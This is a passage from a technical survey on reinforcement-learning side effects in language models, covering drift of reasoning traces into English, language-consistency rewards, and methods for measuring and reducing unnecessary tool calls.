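| OLMo 2 1B | Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2 | 75.8 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
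| Llama 3.2 3B | Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chinese | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Korean | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, also collapsed in Thai and Japanese. Qwen collapsed only in Thai, where its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.3%. The paper links collapse to languages with little training data, but this explains only part of the pattern, since Qwen kept using Ukrainian and Llama mostly kept using Thai. Repeating the runs would show how much collapse depends on whether a model happens to produce English early in training.

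GRPO can produce this drift even if the reward doesn't favor English. If the model reasons better in English, its English rollouts are correct more often, so training makes English more likely.

A further test suggests that the models were using an ability they already had. Before training on Chinese problems, the larger OLMo 2 7B solved 35.8% of the test problems in English but not in Chinese, and 46.4% in both languages. After training and collapse, those shares were 9.9% and 79.7%. Much of the apparent progress in Chinese mathematics therefore came from working in English.

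Accuracy can also rise without language drift. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while 84% of its words stayed Thai. That is nearly as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.3 points in Chinese, and its share of Chinese words rose.

Harder problems make collapse more likely. After 2,000 steps on the grade-school problems alone, 94.0% of Qwen's words were still in Korean, compared with only 14.5% when the training set also included harder problems. The harder mix raised its accuracy on a Korean version of MATH500 from 27.1% to 46.7%. Some of that gain presumably came from practice on harder problems, not from reasoning in English. Supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same problems reached 30.9% accuracy, with 94.5% of words in Korean.

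### Rewards for keeping to one language

DeepSeek met language mixing in R1-Zero and attributed it to the base model's training on both English and Chinese. For R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company introduced a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

DeepSeek adds this number directly to the other rewards. The company compared training with and without it and found that it slightly reduced performance in coding but not in mathematics. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer traces they can read.

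A reward like this treats the two patterns very differently. A trace with 4% foreign words loses 0.04, while a wrong answer loses 1. A trace entirely in the wrong language also loses 1. Suppose GRPO compares four invented rollouts for a Ukrainian problem. Their advantages depend on how much weight the language reward gets:

| Rollout | No language reward | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
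| Correct, in English | +1.00 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Correct, in Ukrainian | +1.00 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, in Ukrainian | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, in Ukrainian | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

At a weight of 1, the correct English solution gets the same advantage as the wrong Ukrainian ones. This stops drift, but the model also learns to avoid a method that worked.

Small amounts of mixing can matter more than you would expect from the 0.04, because GRPO can magnify a tiny difference in reward, as in the goblin example. If four rollouts are all correct, but three are entirely in Ukrainian and the fourth has 2% foreign words, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer among three correct ones. On easy problems, where all the rollouts are often correct, GRPO can therefore penalize even a useful foreign technical term as heavily as a wrong answer.

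*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes several attempts to keep Llama 3.2 3B writing in Ukrainian. The first two in the table add a language reward, and the others change the rollouts or the training problems.

| Training on Ukrainian problems | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Reward for correctness only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Plus 0.5 × share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
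| Plus 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Replace rollouts that are mostly English | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| Lower the sampling temperature of rollouts from 1 to 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Add Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5 | 79.6 |

The language rewards restored Ukrainian, but accuracy was eight to nine points lower than with unrestricted training, which left about half of the original gain. Lowering the temperature kept more of the gain and produced about as much Ukrainian as the first reward. These figures don't support the paper's ranking of the language reward above changes to sampling.

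The accuracy loss was greater on harder problems. With the lower temperature, the model scored 37.4% on a Ukrainian version of MATH500, compared with 35.6% before training and 47.6% after training that let it switch to English.

### Other languages and other subjects

Testing whether mixing itself helps requires changing only the language of the reasoning. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They took about 7,200 English solutions to grade-school problems and made two more versions of each, one fully translated and one that kept most of the reasoning in English but put key terms in the target language. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two 4-billion-parameter base models on each version. All three versions had the same questions in the target language and the same reasoning steps in the same order.

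The test was PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems at several difficulty levels. The table gives accuracy in percent for the Qwen3 copies.

| Language and difficulty | English traces | Translated traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, low | 88.8 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| Korean, medium | 35.2 | 25.6 | 40.8 |
| Chinese, low | 84.0 | 82.4 | 86.4 |
| Chinese, medium | 44.4 | 35.2 | 44.4 |
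| German, low | 81.2 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| German, medium | 32.0 | 32.4 | 34.8 |

Each row is based on 125 problems and two training runs. Of the 36 comparisons between versions across both models, five showed a clear difference, and chance alone would produce about two. All five were for Qwen3, and in each of them English or mixed traces beat translated ones. For Gemma 3, the choice made no clear difference.

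No comparison showed a clear difference between mixed traces and English ones. The Qwen3 copies trained on mixed traces also wrote only 1% of their prose in the target language on medium problems, compared with 10% to 13% on easy ones, so their 40.8% score in Korean came from reasoning almost entirely in English. The experiment supports reasoning in English, at least for Qwen3 when the target language is Korean or Chinese, but gives little reason to think that alternating between languages helps.

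Evidence from Korean is more favourable to mixing. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained nine models from six families on traces that alternate between English and Korean. The small and mid-sized models improved by an average of 18.6 points over nine benchmarks. That figure includes everything the models learned from the new data, so it doesn't measure the effect of mixing. But Son and colleagues also compared mixed traces with single-language traces and found the mixed ones more effective. Their training prompts came from web questions, exams, science and code, so this is also some of the better evidence outside mathematics.

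Some developers deliberately have their models reason in English. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes adapting a tool-using agent for Korean and reports that English reasoning traces worked better than Korean ones, even for Korean prompts. The developers machine-translated 30% of their English traces into Korean and had thirty Korean annotators review samples, but this brought little improvement. They then trained the model on 20,000 Korean prompts with English traces and Korean answers.

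Translated traces may be a poor test of reasoning in Korean, because translation can make the text unnatural. The Korean developers suspected their own data had this problem. Kwon and colleagues checked that their translations kept the content, but an accurate translation can still read awkwardly. A model trained on good reasoning originally written in Korean might do better than either experiment suggests.

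Outside mathematics, drift has shown only a small benefit. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested three versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on general-knowledge questions in Korean. The version that had drifted into English scored 33.4%, compared with 31.5% for the version that still reasoned mostly in Korean and 31.0% for one trained with a language reward. All three scores were low, since guessing on four-choice questions would score about 25%. The version that drifted had also trained on harder problems, which may account for its two-point lead.

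### Whether English reasoning leads to English answers

The worry about spillover is easier to test, because traces and answers can be scored separately. Shafique and Marchisio did this for five reasoning models in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (August 2026). They gave each model PolyMath problems in eight languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu) at four levels of difficulty, and told it to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The table shows how many of the eight languages had fewer than 90% of traces or answers in the requested language at the highest difficulty level.

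| Model | Languages with unreliable traces | Languages with unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6 | 6 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 6 | 6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 5 | 0 |

In four of the models, traces and answers failed in a similar number of languages. Qwen3, the exception most relevant to the dispute, often reasoned in English or Chinese when the problem was in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu, but still answered in the right language. A model can therefore reason in another language without answering in it.

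The language of the trace also doesn't predict when an answer will be in the wrong language. OLMo 3 rarely reasoned in Chinese at any level of difficulty, yet 77.6% of its answers to easy Chinese problems were in Chinese, compared with only 13.9% of its answers to medium ones. Something else about the harder problems must have caused the drop. OLMo 3 also had one more language with unreliable answers than with unreliable traces, so in at least one language the answers were unreliable while the traces were mostly in the right language.

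In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, traces and answers switched languages together. Between easy and medium problems in Bengali, the share of traces in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%, and the share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the problems were harder. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. The two levels contain different problems, but switching out of Swahili probably helped, since the model did so much better on the harder ones.

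Letting a model choose its reasoning language didn't make its answers more reliable. When Shafique and Marchisio dropped the instruction about the reasoning language but kept the one about the answer, the 7B DeepSeek model still had unreliable answers in six languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning went from six such languages to seven. Accuracy barely changed in either model.

Training for reasoning may itself weaken control over the answer's language. Phi-4-mini-reasoning had unreliable answers in six languages, compared with one for Phi-4-mini-instruct, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace. But neither the Qwen3 reasoning model nor its counterpart without separate reasoning had unreliable answers in any language, so the damage is avoidable.

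All these results concern drift. Shafique and Marchisio assign one language to each whole trace, so a Chinese trace with a few English words counts as Chinese. It is still an open question whether such a trace makes a stray English word in the answer more likely. To answer it, researchers would have to count foreign words in both the trace and the answer of each response, and compare responses to the same prompt.

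### When suppression is worth the cost

The best reason to suppress drift is that someone needs to read the trace. A Ukrainian pupil learning how to solve a problem can't learn much from English working, even if the answer is right. A developer serving that pupil may accept losing several points of accuracy, but should first try lowering the rollout temperature or replacing the rollouts that are mostly English. In the Ukrainian experiment, both preserved more accuracy than the language rewards did. The loss may also be small. Qwen3 did as well with German traces as with English ones, and Llama kept reasoning in Chinese without any language reward.

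It is less certain whether readable traces lead people to catch more mistakes. DeepSeek's argument rests on readability and preference, but a reader can like a trace without checking it. Readability also depends on which languages the reader knows. Drift from Ukrainian to English can make auditing easier for a safety auditor who knows only English, while making the product less useful to its Ukrainian-speaking users.

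If users never see the trace, there is little reason to suppress language mixing in it. The developer can let the model reason in English and train it to answer in the user's language, as in the Korean project. The answers then need separate tests at every level of difficulty, because OLMo 3 would have looked much safer if tested only on easy problems. Where users want an explanation, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a short summary or plan in their language. This adds a new source of error, since the summary may not match the reasoning, and someone would have to check that it does.

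**A strict ban on alternation is hard to justify.** The switches take up a small part of the text, and banning them lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 5.6 points on one test and raised it on another. A bilingual reader can follow most of these traces, and software can translate the rest. If a developer still wants a language reward, the reward should exempt technical terms, carry a low weight, and apply only above some threshold of foreign text. Without the threshold, one English word could determine which of several correct rollouts the model learns from.

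Compressing the finished model can change the language of its traces again. Shafique and Marchisio reduced the weights of three reasoning models to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common compression method. The share of Russian problems on which the 7B DeepSeek model reasoned in Russian fell from 88.9% to 61.4%, while the share of Chinese problems on which OLMo 3 reasoned in Chinese rose from 11.3% to 44.2%. A developer who has trained a model to reason in a consistent language should therefore check the traces of the compressed version that users will get.

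## How to tell that a tool call was unnecessary

A tool call is unnecessary if the same model would have answered the same request correctly without it. Unlike a stray Arabic word, which is visible in the answer, an unnecessary web search looks the same as a necessary one, so an investigator has to find out what would have happened without the search. Whether a call is necessary depends on the model, since a small one may need a calculator for 867 × 671 when a larger one doesn't.

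### The overuse rate

Qian and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They give a model each question twice, once without tools and once with tools that it may use or ignore, and calculate

overuse rate = α × β

Here α is the share of all questions that the model gets right without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls at least one tool when it can. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows:

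| Invented results | Calls a tool | Doesn't call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong without tools | 15 | 5 | 20 |

α is 80% and β is 50%, so the overuse rate is 40%. That is a share of all 100 questions. Someone who wants to know how often the model calls a tool on a question it can already solve should look at β. Someone who pays for the calls may care more that 40 of the 55 questions with a call (73%) didn't need one. None of these figures includes the five questions on which the model needed a tool and didn't use it.

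The choice of measure can change which model looks worse. A model that solves fewer problems without tools has fewer opportunities for overuse, so its overuse rate can be lower for that reason alone. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Qian and colleagues report overuse rates of 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B. Without tools, Llama solved 82.3% of the problems and Mistral only 50.6%. Dividing the overuse rates by these scores gives a β of about 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, Llama's overuse rate is again much higher (35.6% against 12.5%), but its β is slightly lower (about 67% against 72%).

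The rate is also the same whether the model makes one call or ten on a question, and it excludes surplus calls on questions that do need a tool. *Search Wisely* (2025) avoids these problems by examining each search step separately and counting those the model could have answered without searching.

### Redundant, irrelevant and verifying calls

A redundant call fetches information the model already has, either from training or from an earlier call. Qian and colleagues found a model that searched for "current richest person" twice in a row. An irrelevant call uses a tool that can't help, such as looking up today's weather to find out what an anemometer measures. Zeng and colleagues count both as overuse.

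Other calls verify an answer that the model already has, or find a source for it. The counterfactual test treats these calls oddly. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 questions right, checks every answer with a tool, and thereby corrects eight of its ten mistakes. The test labels the 90 checks of correct answers unnecessary, although checking raised accuracy from 90% to 98% and the model couldn't know in advance which answers were wrong. It makes more sense to judge the habit of checking than each check. In a simplified version of a condition that Zeng and colleagues derive, a call is worthwhile if

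P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call) > cost of the call ÷ value of a correct answer

The gain in the example is 0.08, so checking is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 12.5 times the resources a check uses.

The reason a model gives for a call doesn't establish whether the call was necessary. In another of Qian and colleagues' examples, a model ran Python to calculate 30 × 40 ÷ 2, saying it wanted to make sure the calculation was accurate. The model described this as verification, but a model that almost never gets such a calculation wrong gains almost nothing from checking it.

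*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) instead grades the calls of agents that work with images. It sorts the unneeded ones into calls that repeat earlier evidence, pursue the wrong target, use the wrong tool, or return evidence that the agent then ignores. In a sample of 300 runs per model, 69.0% of the calls by SenseNova-MARS-8B, one of the models compared, were necessary and returned evidence that the model used. Using the wrong tool was the most common fault in every model. This kind of audit shows developers what to fix, but a grader who reads a transcript can recognise a repeated search more easily than a search for something the model already knew.

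### Hard cases for the definition

Researchers differ widely on how often a model must answer a question correctly without tools before a tool call counts as unnecessary. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* runs each question ten times without tools and calls the tool unnecessary only if all ten answers are right. Zeng and colleagues call a question simple if at least four of eight answers are right. A question that the model gets right half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing the stricter test and a 64% chance of passing the looser one.

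The strict rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of runs increases. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being answered correctly in all of five runs, but only a 46% chance in all of fifteen. In the study's check, the share of arithmetic questions that appeared to need a calculator rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen, averaged over four models.

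There is no obviously right threshold for how often a model must answer correctly without a tool before a call counts as unnecessary, so it is better to report how much the tool changes the chance of a correct answer. If the tool raises that chance from 50% to 95%, the call is valuable even though the model would often have been right without it.

An evaluation that counts unnecessary calls should also count missing ones. Under the strict rule, Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 45% of the arithmetic questions that didn't need it and failed to use it on 24% of those that did. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 31% and 75%. The Llama model looks better on overuse alone, but its main fault was not using the calculator when it should have.

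**Facts that may have changed.** Suppose a user asks who runs a company, and the model remembers a name from its training data. A search is needed only if that person has since left the job, which the model can't know before searching. A fair test therefore has to pool similar questions and measure how often the remembered answer is out of date.

Qian and colleagues distinguish slow-changing facts, such as Tim Cook's association with Apple, from fast-changing ones, such as Apple's newest chip. This is a useful rule of thumb, but even slow-changing facts change eventually. On questions that combine the two kinds, Llama-3.1-70B scored 36% without tools and 63% with them, which shows that many of its searches were needed. But it averaged about two calls per question where Qian and colleagues considered one enough. The answer key also has to be current, because graders using an old one would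 mark outdated answers from memory as right and up-to-date answers from searches as wrong.

If the user asks for sources, a correct answer from memory doesn't meet the request, and a citation from memory may be wrong. The search is then necessary even if it doesn't change the answer. A tool call should therefore count as unnecessary only if the model would have met the whole request without it, not just given the right answer. Searching again for a source the model has already found is still unnecessary.

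### Needing help and getting it

A model can need help and still gain nothing from a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure need and utility separately. They run each task without a tool, with a required tool call, and with the choice left to the model. The model needs help if its answer without the tool isn't good enough, and the tool's utility is the score with it minus the score without it.

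In one test, models described 500 people, things and other entities mentioned in real chats, with web search as the tool. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of them, because its answers without search fell below the top band for factual accuracy. Searching moved 154 of those answers into a higher band, left 188 in the same band and moved 8 down. Of the 150 answers already in the top band, 48 got worse after searching. Those answers could only stay where they were or fall, so random variation in the grading may explain some of these drops.

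GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search on every task, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search, which it did on 32% of tasks. Choosing the better result for each task in hindsight would have given 0.94, which Wu and colleagues describe as an upper bound that no real model could be expected to reach. Some of that gain would also be luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and the better of two runs would tend to score higher than a single run even if searching did nothing. Comparing the 0.94 with the score from the better of two runs without search would show how much of the gain is luck.

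Even offering a tool can change the answer. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 easy questions, each related to a tool that couldn't answer it. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" came with a tool for looking up data such as a city's current population. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it available:

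| Model | Right without the tool (%) | Right with it available (%) | Called it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool on fewer than 8% of the questions, so the calls can't have caused most of the loss. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok made twice as many unnecessary calls and answered every question correctly.

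If a model is less accurate with tools than without them, the difference doesn't measure the harm done by calls, because the tool's description in the prompt may also affect accuracy. To isolate the effect of a call, the tester should leave the description in the prompt and block only the call.

### How often models call tools on easy questions

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest of these surveys. They had 16 models answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems eight times without tools, split the problems into simple and complex for each model, and then had the models answer them again with an optional Python interpreter. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the interpreter for half of the models. The last column combines the results for simple and complex problems, weighted by the number of problems in each group.

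| Model | Simple problems | Calls per problem | Complex problems | Calls per problem | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 0.20 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 0.88 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 → 68.5 | 0.33 | 36.4 → 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 0.98 | 9.0 → 20.1 | 1.26 | 96.3 → 91.8 |
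| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 → 96.9 | 1.20 | 19.3 → 52.7 | 1.83 | 82.0 → 92.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 → 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 → 12.2 | 2.90 | 94.9 → 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 → 97.6 | 0.56 | 8.1 → 10.3 | 0.92 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 → 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 → 8.9 | 0.58 | 77.3 → 34.2 |

Zeng and colleagues found an average of 0.93 calls per simple problem, ranging from 0.09 for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B. Most models called the interpreter nearly as often on simple problems as on complex ones, which is better evidence of poor judgment than the average is. Some of the calls on simple problems were necessary, though, because a model may have got a "simple" problem wrong in up to half of its attempts.

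Fourteen of the 16 models did worse on simple problems when they had the interpreter. The exceptions were SimpleTIR-7B, a model trained to reason with tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude result is suspect because the model scored only 36.4% without tools, less than half the score of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This suggests a fault in the prompt, the connection or the grading. If so, the interpreter may have helped only by avoiding that fault.

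Zeng and colleagues chose the simple problems in a way that exaggerates the losses. The eight runs that decided whether a problem was simple apparently also supplied the score without tools, which makes the comparison subject to regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. The problems that happen to go well enough to count as simple will average 61% in those eight runs, and those that count as complex will average 31%. In new runs with a tool that has no effect, both groups will average about 50%, so the simple group will seem to have lost 11 points and the complex group to have gained 19.

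The effect is small here because most models got nearly all their simple problems right every time. If all of Gemini's errors on simple problems came from such 50% problems, these would make up about 5% of the group, and selection would explain about half a point of its 11.5-point loss. Scores across all problems, which don't depend on the split, fell for 13 of the 15 models for which Zeng and colleagues give the group sizes. Some losses on simple problems also matter less than they seem to. Gemini lost only 2.2 points overall because the interpreter helped it so much on complex problems.

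It is less clear that the calls caused the losses. GLM-4.6 lost 5.0 points on simple problems while making only 0.09 calls per problem. To cause that loss, the calls would have had to change the answer from right to wrong in more than half of the attempts that included one. The prompt that offers the tool, or the software that handles it, may have caused part of the loss, as in Paturi and colleagues' test.

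Zeng and colleagues also used 60 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The losses were larger on these problems, and GPT-5.2 fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on its 50 simple ones. But some groups were very small. ReTool-7B had only one simple problem, and its reported score of 56.93% without tools is impossible for eight attempts.

### When none of the tools can help

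To measure irrelevant calls, Zeng and colleagues used a test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which none of the available tools suits the request. A model passes if it replies without calling a tool. The leading models passed 80.2% of the time on average, and the open-source models 62.5%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models call irrelevant tools to make up for gaps in their reasoning, but this test doesn't show why.

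A model can pass by this standard without answering correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have passed 92% of Paturi and colleagues' questions while answering only 23% correctly, and a model that never used tools would get a perfect score. A useful test therefore has to grade the answers and include requests that do need a tool. When2Tool, the benchmark from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), does both.

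### Asking for an answer before and after each call

In long tasks, each tool call needs to be tested individually. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B that answers multiple-choice questions about images. It can call tools that read text, find objects, crop the picture or estimate depth. Just before and just after each call, the researchers asked the agent for its best answer so far, as a single letter. These forced answers weren't included in the agent's own run, so they couldn't influence what it did next.

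Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed the agent's provisional answer from wrong to right, 9.9% changed it from right to wrong, and 78.3% left its correctness unchanged. The net gain was only about two correct provisional answers per 100 calls.

Some of the harm seems to come from the agent relying too much on tool output. In a smaller sample, Liu and colleagues found 309 cases where the agent's provisional answer was right and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (14%). This figure is rough because another language model judged the tool outputs, and two runs of that judge disagreed on 35% of the sample. A controlled test gave a clearer result. When the model received a false message that an object in plain view was absent, it assigned an average probability of 14% to seeing the object, compared with 99% after a true message.

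The 78.3% is not a count of useless calls, for several reasons:

- The benefit may come later. Cropping a picture may not change the provisional answer, but it can make a sign legible to the next tool.
- Several calls may work together. If the agent has to count chairs in two rooms, neither count alone may be enough to correct the total.
- The agent may become more certain. A call that raises the probability of the right option from 40% to 90% leaves the answer unchanged if that option was already in the lead.
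- The earlier answer may have been a lucky guess. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and a call that then supplies real evidence appears to have done nothing.

Even a tool call that corrects a provisional answer may be unnecessary if the agent would have corrected the mistake by thinking a little longer.

Blocking calls is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues trained a small program on other image questions to decide which of the agent's calls to block. The program cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.00, while accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. Together, the blocked calls made almost no difference to accuracy, though some may have helped on particular questions and others done harm.

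To judge a single call, a tester can save the agent's state just before it, then continue many times with the call and many times without it. The difference in final accuracy shows how much the call helped. This takes a lot of computation, since an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 90% and a 95% success rate requires about 430 continuations of each kind. Pooling similar calls, such as all second searches with the same query, and running each a few times is usually more practical. Tools that send messages or change files also need simulated results, as in OpenAI's replays of Codex sessions.

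## Why training produces unnecessary tool calls and how to reduce them

A reward for correct answers alone makes tool calls free, and in several experiments models made more of them as training went on. Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to solve hard mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using supervised fine-tuning first and then DAPO, a variant of GRPO. During the reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on problems from the AIME competition. (The paper's introduction also mentions a 65% increase during training, but that figure compares two groups of finished models, which averaged 1.42 and 0.86 calls on simple problems.)

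The extra calls might have been worth making, since the same model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 10.4% before any of this training to 40.0% after it. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained the finished models further with a small penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct attempt. Across three tests, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its accuracy went from 51.9% to 50.8%. The 32B model's average fell from 2.8 calls to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly. Most of the calls had therefore added little. The new runs also used twice as many rollouts per problem, so the penalty may not explain the whole change.

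Search agents show a similar pattern. In *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent was rewarded only for its answers. By step 50 it had almost stopped trying to answer questions without searching, and by the end of training nearly half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026), searches per training batch rose from about 320 to over 370 in 300 steps.

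Zeng and colleagues' condition for a worthwhile call explains this growth. If calls carry no penalty, a call is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer, even by one in ten thousand.

However, models trained this way don't always end up making more calls than they did before. Before training, Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, using a standard tool-use prompt, averaged 3.43 searches on multi-step questions and 2.27 on simpler ones. After training with a correctness reward, it averaged 3.16 and 1.41. The growth in searches happened during the training run, so comparing only the untrained and finished models would not reveal it.

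### Misjudging what the model can do

Zeng and colleagues also argue that models underestimate their own abilities. They had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate its success rate to within about three percentage points. This avoids the selection effect in their survey, where they used eight attempts to decide which problems counted as simple. They then ran each problem eight times with an optional Python interpreter.

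Models didn't consistently make fewer calls as their ability rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved over 90% of the time unaided. The interpreter helped it most on problems with an unaided success rate of 20% to 40%, and lowered its accuracy once that rate passed about 80%. On problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, it often made no calls, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

The surplus calls don't prove that the models misjudged their own abilities, because even a model that judged them perfectly would have no reason to avoid a call that carries no penalty. The missing calls are better evidence of misjudgment, since the models had no penalty to avoid by skipping them. But many of the problems with missing calls were probably competition problems, where a model may skip a call because it doesn't know what to compute.

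*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* proposes instead that models have the relevant information but don't act on it. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 15 kinds of single-step task in easy, medium and hard versions. The tasks test calculation, factual recall and careful execution, such as tracing what a program does. The hard recall tasks ask about invented people and events, so no model could know the answers.

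The researchers gave each model 900 practice tasks without tools and noted which ones it failed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They tested the classifier on 2,250 new tasks. When one task that needed a tool and one that didn't were picked at random, the classifier scored the one that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

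The paper's title overstates this result. The model's internal state encodes the question, so a classifier can learn that trillion-sized numbers usually lead to failure even if the model makes no such assessment. The classifier detects more than difficulty level, because it still got 83% to 96% of comparisons right within a single level. But when the researchers applied it without retraining to six sets of search questions, the figure fell to between 67% and 80%, so part of the signal is specific to the benchmark. The model could still use the rest, but its tool calls don't reflect it.

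### Meaningless cues that trigger a tool

A model can also learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant cue, such as the web-index tag that Yang and colleagues planted. They call this a spurious correlation and define it by two conditions. The cue must make the call much more likely:

P(call | question, cue) ≫ P(call | question)

The model must also be at least as likely to be right without the call. A model that habitually makes such calls can easily do well on a test of final answers, because it can ignore what it finds.

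Their training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which may benefit from Python. In each run they added one cue to all the questions of one kind. They then gave the trained model problems that didn't need the tool in question, with and without the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of searching on mathematics problems:

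| Cue added to factual questions in training | Harder problems (DeepMath) | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| A tag resembling a web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| The tag "[REFERENCE]" | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer between answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |

In models trained without cues, the same additions changed the search rate by less than two points. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points alongside the 39-point increase, so anyone who looked only at accuracy scores would hardly have noticed the increase.

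Code-like cues on the mathematics problems, such as a Jupyter notebook header or the tag "[CODE]", had no comparable effect. The header and the tag changed the rate of Python calls on factual questions by at most 3.8 points. This is within the noise, since a code-like cue changed the rate by up to 5.3 points even in models trained without such cues.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's competence with each tool. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems. They conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well, and they warn that more capable agents may be more vulnerable.

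A simpler reading is that training reinforced searching and barely changed the use of Python, so only searching could become linked to a cue. One way to test this is with a model that is already expert with Python and has nothing left to learn from the training problems. A code-like cue should become a trigger for that model if competence is what matters, but not if reinforcement is. The experiment can't decide between the two explanations because it covered only one 7B model, with one run per condition, and the model learned to use only one tool better.

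The meaning of the cue seems to matter too. Code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, even though the model learned to search in those runs. But the instruction about answer tags had the largest effect on the harder problems, even though it has no obvious connection with searching. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model associates this format with systems that look things up.

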